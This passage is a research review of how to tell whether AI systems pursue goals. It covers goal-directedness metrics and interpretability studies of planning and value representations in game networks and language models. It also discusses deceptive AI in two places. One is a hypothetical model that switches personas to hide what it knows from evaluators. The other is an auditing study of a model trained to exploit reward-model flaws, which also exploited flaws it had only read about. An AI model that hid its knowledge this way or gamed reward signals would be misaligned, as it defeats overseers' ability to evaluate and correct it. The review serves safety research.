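Even if the Assistant never drifted, the system might have goals that are not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network only simulates characters, and all goals belong to those characters. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. If the shoggoth view is right, the Assistant's utility function could match the principal's perfectly while the network controlling it had different goals.

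The evidence is mixed on whether a model has preferences outside the Assistant's replies. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. An agent with goals of its own might have shown them there, but nothing in the output suggested any. Some preferences did appear in another test, where a user's message described a coin toss that would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a pleasant probability puzzle (heads) or a request to help poison a city's water (tails). When the model had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, whereas the pretrained model it came from typically gave the two outcomes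 about equal probability.

This could mean that the weights have acquired preferences of their own, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text the model writes. Either explanation counts against treating the trained model as a neutral simulator and makes it risky to test only the Assistant's replies.

A third possibility is that a mechanism selects personas, with no hidden agent behind them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, since Bob doesn't know what happened. An evaluator who examined Alice and Bob separately would find two honest agents, and would discover the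 deception only by testing how the model chooses between them.

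## Detecting agents and measuring goal-directedness

Even after deciding whether a utility function would describe the weights, a persona or a deployed system, we still need to determine whether that thing pursues goals at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test. An observer can take the physical stance, predicting a system from its construction and the laws of physics, or the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent and predicting it from its supposed beliefs and desires. Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified to the extent that it helps the observer predict what the system does. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. But most people could predict a Go program's play much better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its weights.

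### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by a goal together with a procedure that usually picks the best action for reaching it. If the two kinds of system are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

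where M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the same average over devices.

The experiment tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and occasionally took a wrong step. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

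| Behaviour | −ln M_device | −ln M_agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 100% |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

In the second row, the observed moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The third row shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent.

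The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. Describing the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal predicted this path much worse than describing it as a device (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but describing it as an agent that could change goals predicted the path much better (30.3). Similarly, a system that pursued something other than the four balloons might look like a device.

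For a neural network, the observer would need a much larger set of devices. If she allows every computable device and favours short programs, the agent description can beat the best device description by at most a fixed amount, because any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a general planning program. If she also penalizes devices for long computations but doesn't penalize agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest countering this by penalizing complicated utility functions more heavily. They accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer.

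Under their approach, a system can be an agent without searching through plans. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well by reacting to each position. It might have no mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but the goal of winning is still the simplest description of its play.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. This definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is well suited to reducing the flow of water, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

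In the main example, a mouse can go left or right on icy ground. It has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and the cheese has a 0.9 probability of being on the right. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of the time if it goes right, and 30 per cent of the time if it goes left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should learn to go left. It should also learn to go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse in the opposite direction to the one it chose.

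These experiments change what Kenton and colleagues call mechanisms, the rules by which one variable depends on others. The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for instance over repeated trials. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, would not test whether it adapts.

The discovery algorithm first finds out which variables and mechanisms affect which others. To test whether one thing affects another, it holds everything else fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. It then looks for decisions and utilities among the mechanisms that respond to one another. Applied to the travel assistant, the procedure might go as follows:

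1. Change how reliable the Frankfurt connection is, and check whether the assistant changes its bookings.
2. Let the user attend the meeting by video wherever she is, so that arriving late no longer matters for the meeting. If the assistant stops responding to the connection's reliability, it valued punctuality only as a means.
3. Arrange for a colleague to buy the ticket regardless of what the assistant chooses. If the assistant chose flights for their consequences, its choice should stop responding to their reliability.

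A variable counts as a utility if the policy responds to its mechanism even when the variable has no further effects, and if that response disappears when the policy's own actions have no effects. These conditions let the method distinguish ends from means, which a record of bookings can't do.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct decisions and utilities under strong assumptions. One is that every agent maximizes expected utility after every intervention, so the theorem can't establish that a network does. Another is that agents break ties in a fixed way. The tie-breaking assumption matters in step 3, where a language model might well keep recommending the reliable flight because it was trained to give good answers. The algorithm then wouldn't classify its booking as a decision.

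A more basic problem is that a trained network may not be an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once training has frozen it, whereas the training process is. The frozen policy is like a thermostat that will not adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, even though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues also analyze an actor and a critic during training, and identify both as agents. The actor tries to get a high rating from the critic, and the critic tries to predict reward. The utilities of these two agents do not automatically belong to the policy that engineers deploy.

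A language model can respond to news in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. To apply the test, an evaluator would have to tell the model about each change, confirm that it believed the news, and treat its response as a change of policy. But she could equally treat the response as the same policy acting on a new input. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that this choice can decide the result, because one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

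### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a utility function U than by assuming it acts at random.

To calculate it, the observer needs to know what pursuing U looks like at every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, she takes the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. When there is one decision, these policies have the Boltzmann form, with β in place of 1/T:

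π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b, s)), summed over the available actions b,

where EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more reliably. For a series of decisions, a "soft" value that takes later choices into account replaces EU. The score of the actual policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

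where n is the number of actions available, the sum runs over decisions, and E_π is the average over what π actually does.

Suppose the assistant repeatedly chooses between two flights, one of which is better according to U. A random guess gives each choice a probability of one half, so its average log-probability is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69.

- If the assistant always picks the better flight, the prediction approaches certainty as β grows, and its log-probability approaches 0. The score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), or exactly ln 2.
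- If it picks the better flight 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is also 80 per cent. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.
- If it picks the better flight half the time, the score is 0.

MacDermott and colleagues get the same scores, 0.69 and 0.19, for a mouse choosing whether to move towards cheese. The score measures the evidence for the goal over random choice, so at 0.19 nats per choice, ten independent bookings typically favour the goal by about seven to one.

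Multiplying U by a positive constant, or adding any constant to it, leaves the score unchanged, as it should. A system also scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. But β can be negative, so an assistant that picks the better flight only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than chance would remove this symmetry.

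When nobody knows which utility function to test, the observer chooses a class of them and takes the highest score:

MEG_class(π) = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π).

For a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't, the class effectively contains three utility functions: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours not getting it, and one that ranks both outcomes equally. The first two always receive equal scores because of the symmetry.

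### What the experiments measured

The algorithm for computing MEG compares the utility of the real policy with that of π_β. It raises β if the real policy's utility is higher, lowers β if it is lower, and stops when the two match. If U is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a small neural network and adjusts the network at the same time. This search can miss the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

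MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a windy 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They lengthened the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each length.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Highest score found with U unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

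The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task got easier, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The highest score across utility functions stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward, for which the policy was optimal, so an analyst who took the best-scoring function to be the agent's utility would have been wrong.

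In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the policy act at random some of the time. With 10 per cent randomness, the score was only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 with U unknown. The gap is probably due to the method modelling mistakes with π_β, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else.

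Neither experiment involved a language model, and scaling the method up to one would be hard. The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it may be intractable in large environments. The observer must also decide which variables the utility can depend on. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The observer would instead have to choose effects of the text, such as arrival times, and might miss the effect that mattered.

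### Comparing ways of generating a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a score that is easier to compute. Their idea is to ask how a policy might have arisen. One procedure picks a policy at random. Another picks a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A further variant makes the reward sparse, so that only a few states matter and a good policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio such as

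G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random policy).

Calculating these probabilities directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples from both procedures. If the examples are balanced and the classifier gives π a probability p of coming from the sparse-reward procedure, then G(π) = p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives G(π) = 4.

In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue that a policy had been optimized for a reward was that it less often chose actions that left it in the same state. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, calculating the loss on either every token or one random token per sequence. A classifier trained on the models' activations could also distinguish the two kinds of training on a different mathematics dataset, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per sequence between the two.

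It is doubtful that this last experiment measured goal-directedness. Predicting one token in a solution does not require more planning than predicting all of them, and training on fewer tokens may change the model less. The classifier could have detected the size of that change. Even in the small environments, a high ratio indicates that a policy resembles those optimized for some reward, but does not identify that reward.

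### Capability and willingness in language models

An assistant that books a bad flight may not be trying, or may be unable to compare timetables. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model's abilities one at a time. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

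GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

Here R_actual is the model's average performance, R_random is what random actions would achieve, and R_capable is what the model could achieve by fully using its abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers added the errors from that test to the true heights of the blocks, picked the two that then looked tallest, and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. R_capable is the average height over many such simulations. If random towers average 15 cm, R_capable is 17.4 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.8 cm, then its goal-directedness (GD) is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

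Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or to build the towers while random errors and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Each model scored fairly consistently across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

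The models tested are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses. The researchers' interpretation also assumes that the separate tests cover every ability the full task needs. A model might measure well and plan well but be bad at keeping track of both, in which case part of the shortfall is a lack of capability. Like Hägele and colleagues' measure, the formula scores a model against its assigned goal, so a model that also had the goal of finishing quickly could get a low score for taking few measurements.

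Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating grids. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, which could equally reflect limited ability or weak pursuit of the goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to always go right.

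Some grids also contained keys. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, and 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. Where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It may have a weak habit of collecting keys, or may believe a key could turn out to be useful. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent), but with only 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could be due to chance.

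### The observer-dependence objection

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits an observer's model, not a property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases where behaviour can't reveal a goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese may move just like one wandering at random. The same is true if every path leads into a black hole. They regard these problems as technical and fairly easy to fix. MEG is zero when a system cannot affect the outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which is the right conclusion about the mouse. Everitt and colleagues' correction for capability also helps when the system is unable to reach its goal.

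Their next premise is that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that heads for cheese might want this piece, any cheese, food in general or relief from hunger. Experiments such as replacing the cheese with bread can settle many of these questions, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. So the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine its exact goal. There can still be a fact about how well a stated goal predicts that behaviour, just as a car has a definite speed relative to the road even though it has no absolute speed.

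Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual causal diagrams describe one agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's policy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer can hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment, but the score then holds only against that opponent, which is a serious limitation for systems that interact with people and other AI agents. Even if the full calculation takes too much computation to carry out, the quantity it defines could still be objective.

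They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different internal states can implement the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on the environment. A mouse might look for something yellow and reach cheese only because the cheese in its world is yellow. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. But the weights determine how each network classifies any input, so running the networks on examples from both tasks could reveal what the probes missed. The failure of these probes is also little evidence about methods that examine activations while a network runs. In the mouse's case, offering it yellow plastic would help show whether it was looking for cheese or for something yellow.

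The last premise concerns Dennett's account. If attributing a goal is justified whenever it predicts behaviour well, several attributions can be justified at once, so a measure based on this account cannot reveal the one true goal. This seems correct, but two observers who choose the same variables, class of utility functions and model of mistakes will calculate the same MEG score for the same policy, whatever they think of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, though they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations.

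### What a high score licenses

A high MEG score shows that pursuit of U predicts the system's choices much better than chance does in the situations tested. Chance is a weak baseline, so a system that doesn't pursue U can also score highly. If the direct flight is always the better one, an assistant with a fixed habit of booking direct flights gets the full 0.69 nats per choice. Orseau and colleagues' method would also include the rule "book the direct flight" as a possible explanation, and this rule predicts those bookings just as well. Varying which flight is better separates the two explanations, because the habit then scores zero if it picks the better flight only half the time.

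Even when the habit is ruled out, the score does not identify a unique utility function. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome, provided the observer considers every utility function over each. For example, if the choice of flight affects the user's meeting only through her arrival time, an assistant that cares about the meeting will score at least as high for arrival time as for the meeting.

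The score also does not show how far apart the outcomes are in utility, which the utility-match definition requires. Suppose an assistant always picks the best outcome in the Oslo example when the outcomes are certain. It gets the maximum score whether the direct flight is worth 0.75 or 0.95, although those values favour different tickets once the connection might fail. Its choices are strong evidence that it pursues something like what the user wants, but she cannot predict from its score which ticket it will buy when the connection is uncertain.

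## Looking for goals, plans and beliefs inside the network

When several utility functions fit the same bookings, researchers may be able to rule some out by examining the activations that produced the bookings. They would have strong support for a decision-theoretic description of the travel assistant if they found representations of its goal and of relevant facts, such as the risk of missing the Frankfurt connection, and a process that combines the two to choose a flight.

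A successful probe doesn't show that the assistant uses the information, so researchers have to edit the activations and watch what changes. They also have to check that the edit has the expected effects, because damaging a network almost anywhere will alter its behaviour. Raising the represented risk of delay should make the assistant avoid Frankfurt when the user needs to be on time, but make no difference to its bookings when she doesn't. It should also raise the assistant's risk estimate when someone asks for one. Raising the represented importance of punctuality should change the bookings but not the risk estimate. If no edit can change one of these representations without changing the other, the network may not represent beliefs and goals separately.

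Researchers have come closest to this standard with small networks that play games.

### A maze network with an editable target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

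One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that valued both the cheese and the corner might sensibly go for whichever took fewer steps, but it would have no reason to care how close the cheese was through a wall.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels were active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these eleven channels with activations from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, and the network often headed for the matching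 part of the maze.

This control was only partial. The researchers measured it by the average per-step probability of moving along the path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but in decision-theoretic terms the edit looks more like a change of belief, because the network still seeks cheese but acts as if the cheese were somewhere else. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network ignore the cheese, often as though it could not see any. If the vector measured how much the network valued cheese, adding it might be expected to make the network seek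 cheese more, but it did not. They also did not identify a process that compares routes, so learned reactions to cheese and corners could explain the results.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A DRC, a type of network that runs the same layers several times before each move, can learn to play Sokoban well through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game.

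Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read the agent's activations at a single square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when they made the agent wait five steps before moving. The agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the point in training when these representations formed.

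For the intervention, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the required direction to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's own path | Same edit, random vectors | Path of a box | Same edit, random vectors |
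|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the represented plan guides the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which a decoded route encounters a problem and then changes. The edits also overwrite the plan, so they cannot show what goal or knowledge of the game produced it.

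In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network represents its actions about 50 steps in advance. It also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network forms its plan. They identified 59 channels that hold planned movements. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

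The network begins with short fragments of path next to the boxes and targets. Learned filters then extend each fragment one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same filters pass back along the path, erasing the path that led to the dead end. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The filters encode where a push in each direction leads, so they contain part of a model of the game, and the targets supply the goal.

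The network therefore seems to have all three ingredients, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the path activations work like a value function, because the network uses their strength to choose between routes.

The reward in training included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the path activations do not get weaker as a route gets longer. The network tends to take short routes because the fragments of a short route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. A utility function fitted to the network's ordinary play would probably include a penalty per step, and an analyst would compare that penalty with the principal's. The researchers found no such penalty in the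 learned values, so the tendency to take short routes comes from the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot settle this kind of question, but internal evidence largely settles it in this case.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead on its own. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They call the player's move the first move, the opponent's reply the second, and the player's next move the third.

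Their main method, activation patching, was to run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for instance with one piece added, and then copy the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the correct move, that square held information the network needed. Patching the square where the piece would land on the third move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares not directly involved in the alteration or in the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

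They also found a single attention weight that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same attention pattern. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they chose puzzles where it was likely to. They could not fully explain why the square of the opponent's reply mattered less. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. We can know which moves the network considers without knowing where, if anywhere,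 it represents winning as its goal.

### Value neurons in language models

Large language models are harder to break down into components, so researchers have mostly looked for just one, an internal estimate of value. The probe that replaced a critic showed that a policy's own activations can contain such an estimate. Two other studies tested whether changing the estimate affects the model's behavior.

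Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to estimate V(s), the chance that a partly written answer s will turn out correct, from a language model's activations. The small network learned by reducing the temporal-difference error

δ = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}),

the change in estimated value from one token to the next, with a discount γ. At the end of the answer, the actual reward (1 if it is correct, 0 if not) replaces the next estimate. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. Less than 1 per cent of the inputs were enough to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, about as well as with all of them. They call these inputs value neurons.

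One experiment tested whether the neurons matter by setting 1 per cent of the neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and giving the model mathematics problems. The figures are averages over layers 2 to 5.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
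| Neurons that a standard pruning method ranks highest | 65.8% |

Removing value neurons from layer 2 also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

General damage to the network could produce the same contrast, because reasoning problems need long answers and factual questions usually need short ones. If removing the neurons raised the chance of a fatal error from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent per token, the chance of completing a 300-token solution without one would fall from 74 to 22 per cent, while for a five-token answer it would fall only from 99.5 to 97.5 per cent. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Also, a network that lost only its estimate of success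 should misjudge when to persist or start again, but would not necessarily become much worse at mathematics.

### Expecting success and wanting an outcome

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for effects on persistence. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the criterion. In the next paragraph, the researchers compared the activations of another model, Qwen3-8B, before and after the text met the criterion:

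v = mean activation after − mean activation before, averaged over conversations.

The resulting direction v, called the value axis, also distinguished the two kinds of text for criteria that were not used to construct it. On competition mathematics problems, activity along the axis dropped just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed its approach. On programming problems, activity was higher for correct code than for code with bugs. Adding the direction to the model's activations made it backtrack less, report more confidence in its answers and write fewer comments in its code. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects.

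The axis therefore seems to influence whether the model persists, but expecting to succeed is different from wanting the result. In tasks where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a signal could represent either. To separate them, researchers could give a model an easy task whose outcome it disfavours and a hard task whose outcome it favours. The signal should be higher for the easy task if it represents confidence, and higher for the hard task if it represents wanting.

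Jiang and colleagues have some evidence that the value axis measures confidence. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word in a list, such as "grapefruit". The rate at which the copies chose the preferred word rose from 27 to 88 per cent, but the share of trials in which the axis was most active on that word rose only from 21 to 36 per cent. If the axis were the model's utility function, its ranking of the words should have matched the choices much more closely.

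They also built a second direction, the boundary axis, by comparing the paragraph in which the player first met the criterion with the paragraph after it had received approval. When the preferred word appeared in the user's list, before the model chose a word, training increased activity along the boundary axis but hardly changed it along the value axis. In the original model, strengthening a listed word along the boundary axis raised the rate at which the model chose it from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent, while strengthening it along the value axis did not raise the rate.

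The boundary axis is therefore the better candidate for representing the model's goals, though six percentage points over ten words is a small effect. The axis may also represent what the user will approve of, which a model can represent without having the user's approval as a goal.

### When a representation counts as a belief

Finding beliefs raises similar problems. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that economists can learn a person's beliefs by offering her bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter everything inside the model. Models now book flights and run software, so their behaviour provides more evidence than it did in 2024, but there is still a strong case for looking inside them.

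Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it tracks the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: its values are consistent, so that a sentence and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

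The conditions are partly a response to failures that the two philosophers had documented earlier. Probes trained on labelled true and false sentences often did badly on negated versions of similar sentences. Another method, which needed no labels, looked for a feature that gave opposite answers to a sentence and its negation, but features unrelated to truth can do that. For example, a probe that returns 1 for sentences without the word "not" and 0 for their negations is coherent, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true.

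A probe's accuracy can also mislead when truth and approval are correlated. During training, people usually reward true answers, so a network may represent "this is true" and "this will be approved" with a single direction. Even if it represents them separately, the probe may find the wrong one. If people would approve of 95 per cent of the true sentences in a data set and 5 per cent of the false ones, a perfect detector of approval is also a 95 per cent accurate detector of truth. To tell which one the probe has found, researchers have to test it on sentences where truth and approval differ, such as popular myths and unwelcome facts.

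The value axis, for example, could be mistaken for a measure of correctness because it is more active on correct code than on faulty code. But training a model to prefer a word also raises the axis's activity on that word, and a word in a list is neither true nor false. Putting the preferred word in a program's variable names even made the model write fewer comments, as if it had become more confident in the program. If an evaluator used such a direction to read the assistant's beliefs about connections, direct flights might look safer simply because training had rewarded recommending them.

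### Auditing a model with a planted objective

One way to test methods for finding goals is to apply them to a model whose goal is already known. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They taught a model about supposed flaws in the reward models that companies use in training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited other flaws it had only read about. This is evidence that it had a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favoured, not just a set of separately trained habits.

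Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them, which could inspect the model's weights and training data, uncovered it. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in revealing ways and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not uncover the objective.

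The exercise shows that outsiders can find a hidden objective, but the successful teams had access to the training data, so it is hard to say how much the internal evidence contributed. The objective was also planted, using documents that described the flaws the model exploited. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in the training data, and might be too complex to state in a sentence. Even a correct description, such as "it does what reward models favour", is far less than a utility function, because it does not specify how the model would weigh a higher score against harm to its user.

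### How cleanly beliefs and goals divide

The Sokoban network offers the best evidence for a division between beliefs and goals. Its filters encode the effects of moves and extend paths in the same way wherever the targets are, so the network can apply the same knowledge to different arrangements of targets, much as an agent with separate beliefs and goals would. But a strong path activation on a square indicates where the box will go, that the route is viable and that the network favours it. Changing that activation therefore changes the prediction, the evaluation and the plan together.

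The value and boundary axes have different effects in language models, which suggests that confidence and preference are somewhat separate. But a rewarded word also affects a model's confidence in a program, which suggests that the separation is incomplete. No experiment on these axes has changed a model's preference between outcomes while showing that its beliefs about how to reach them stayed the same.

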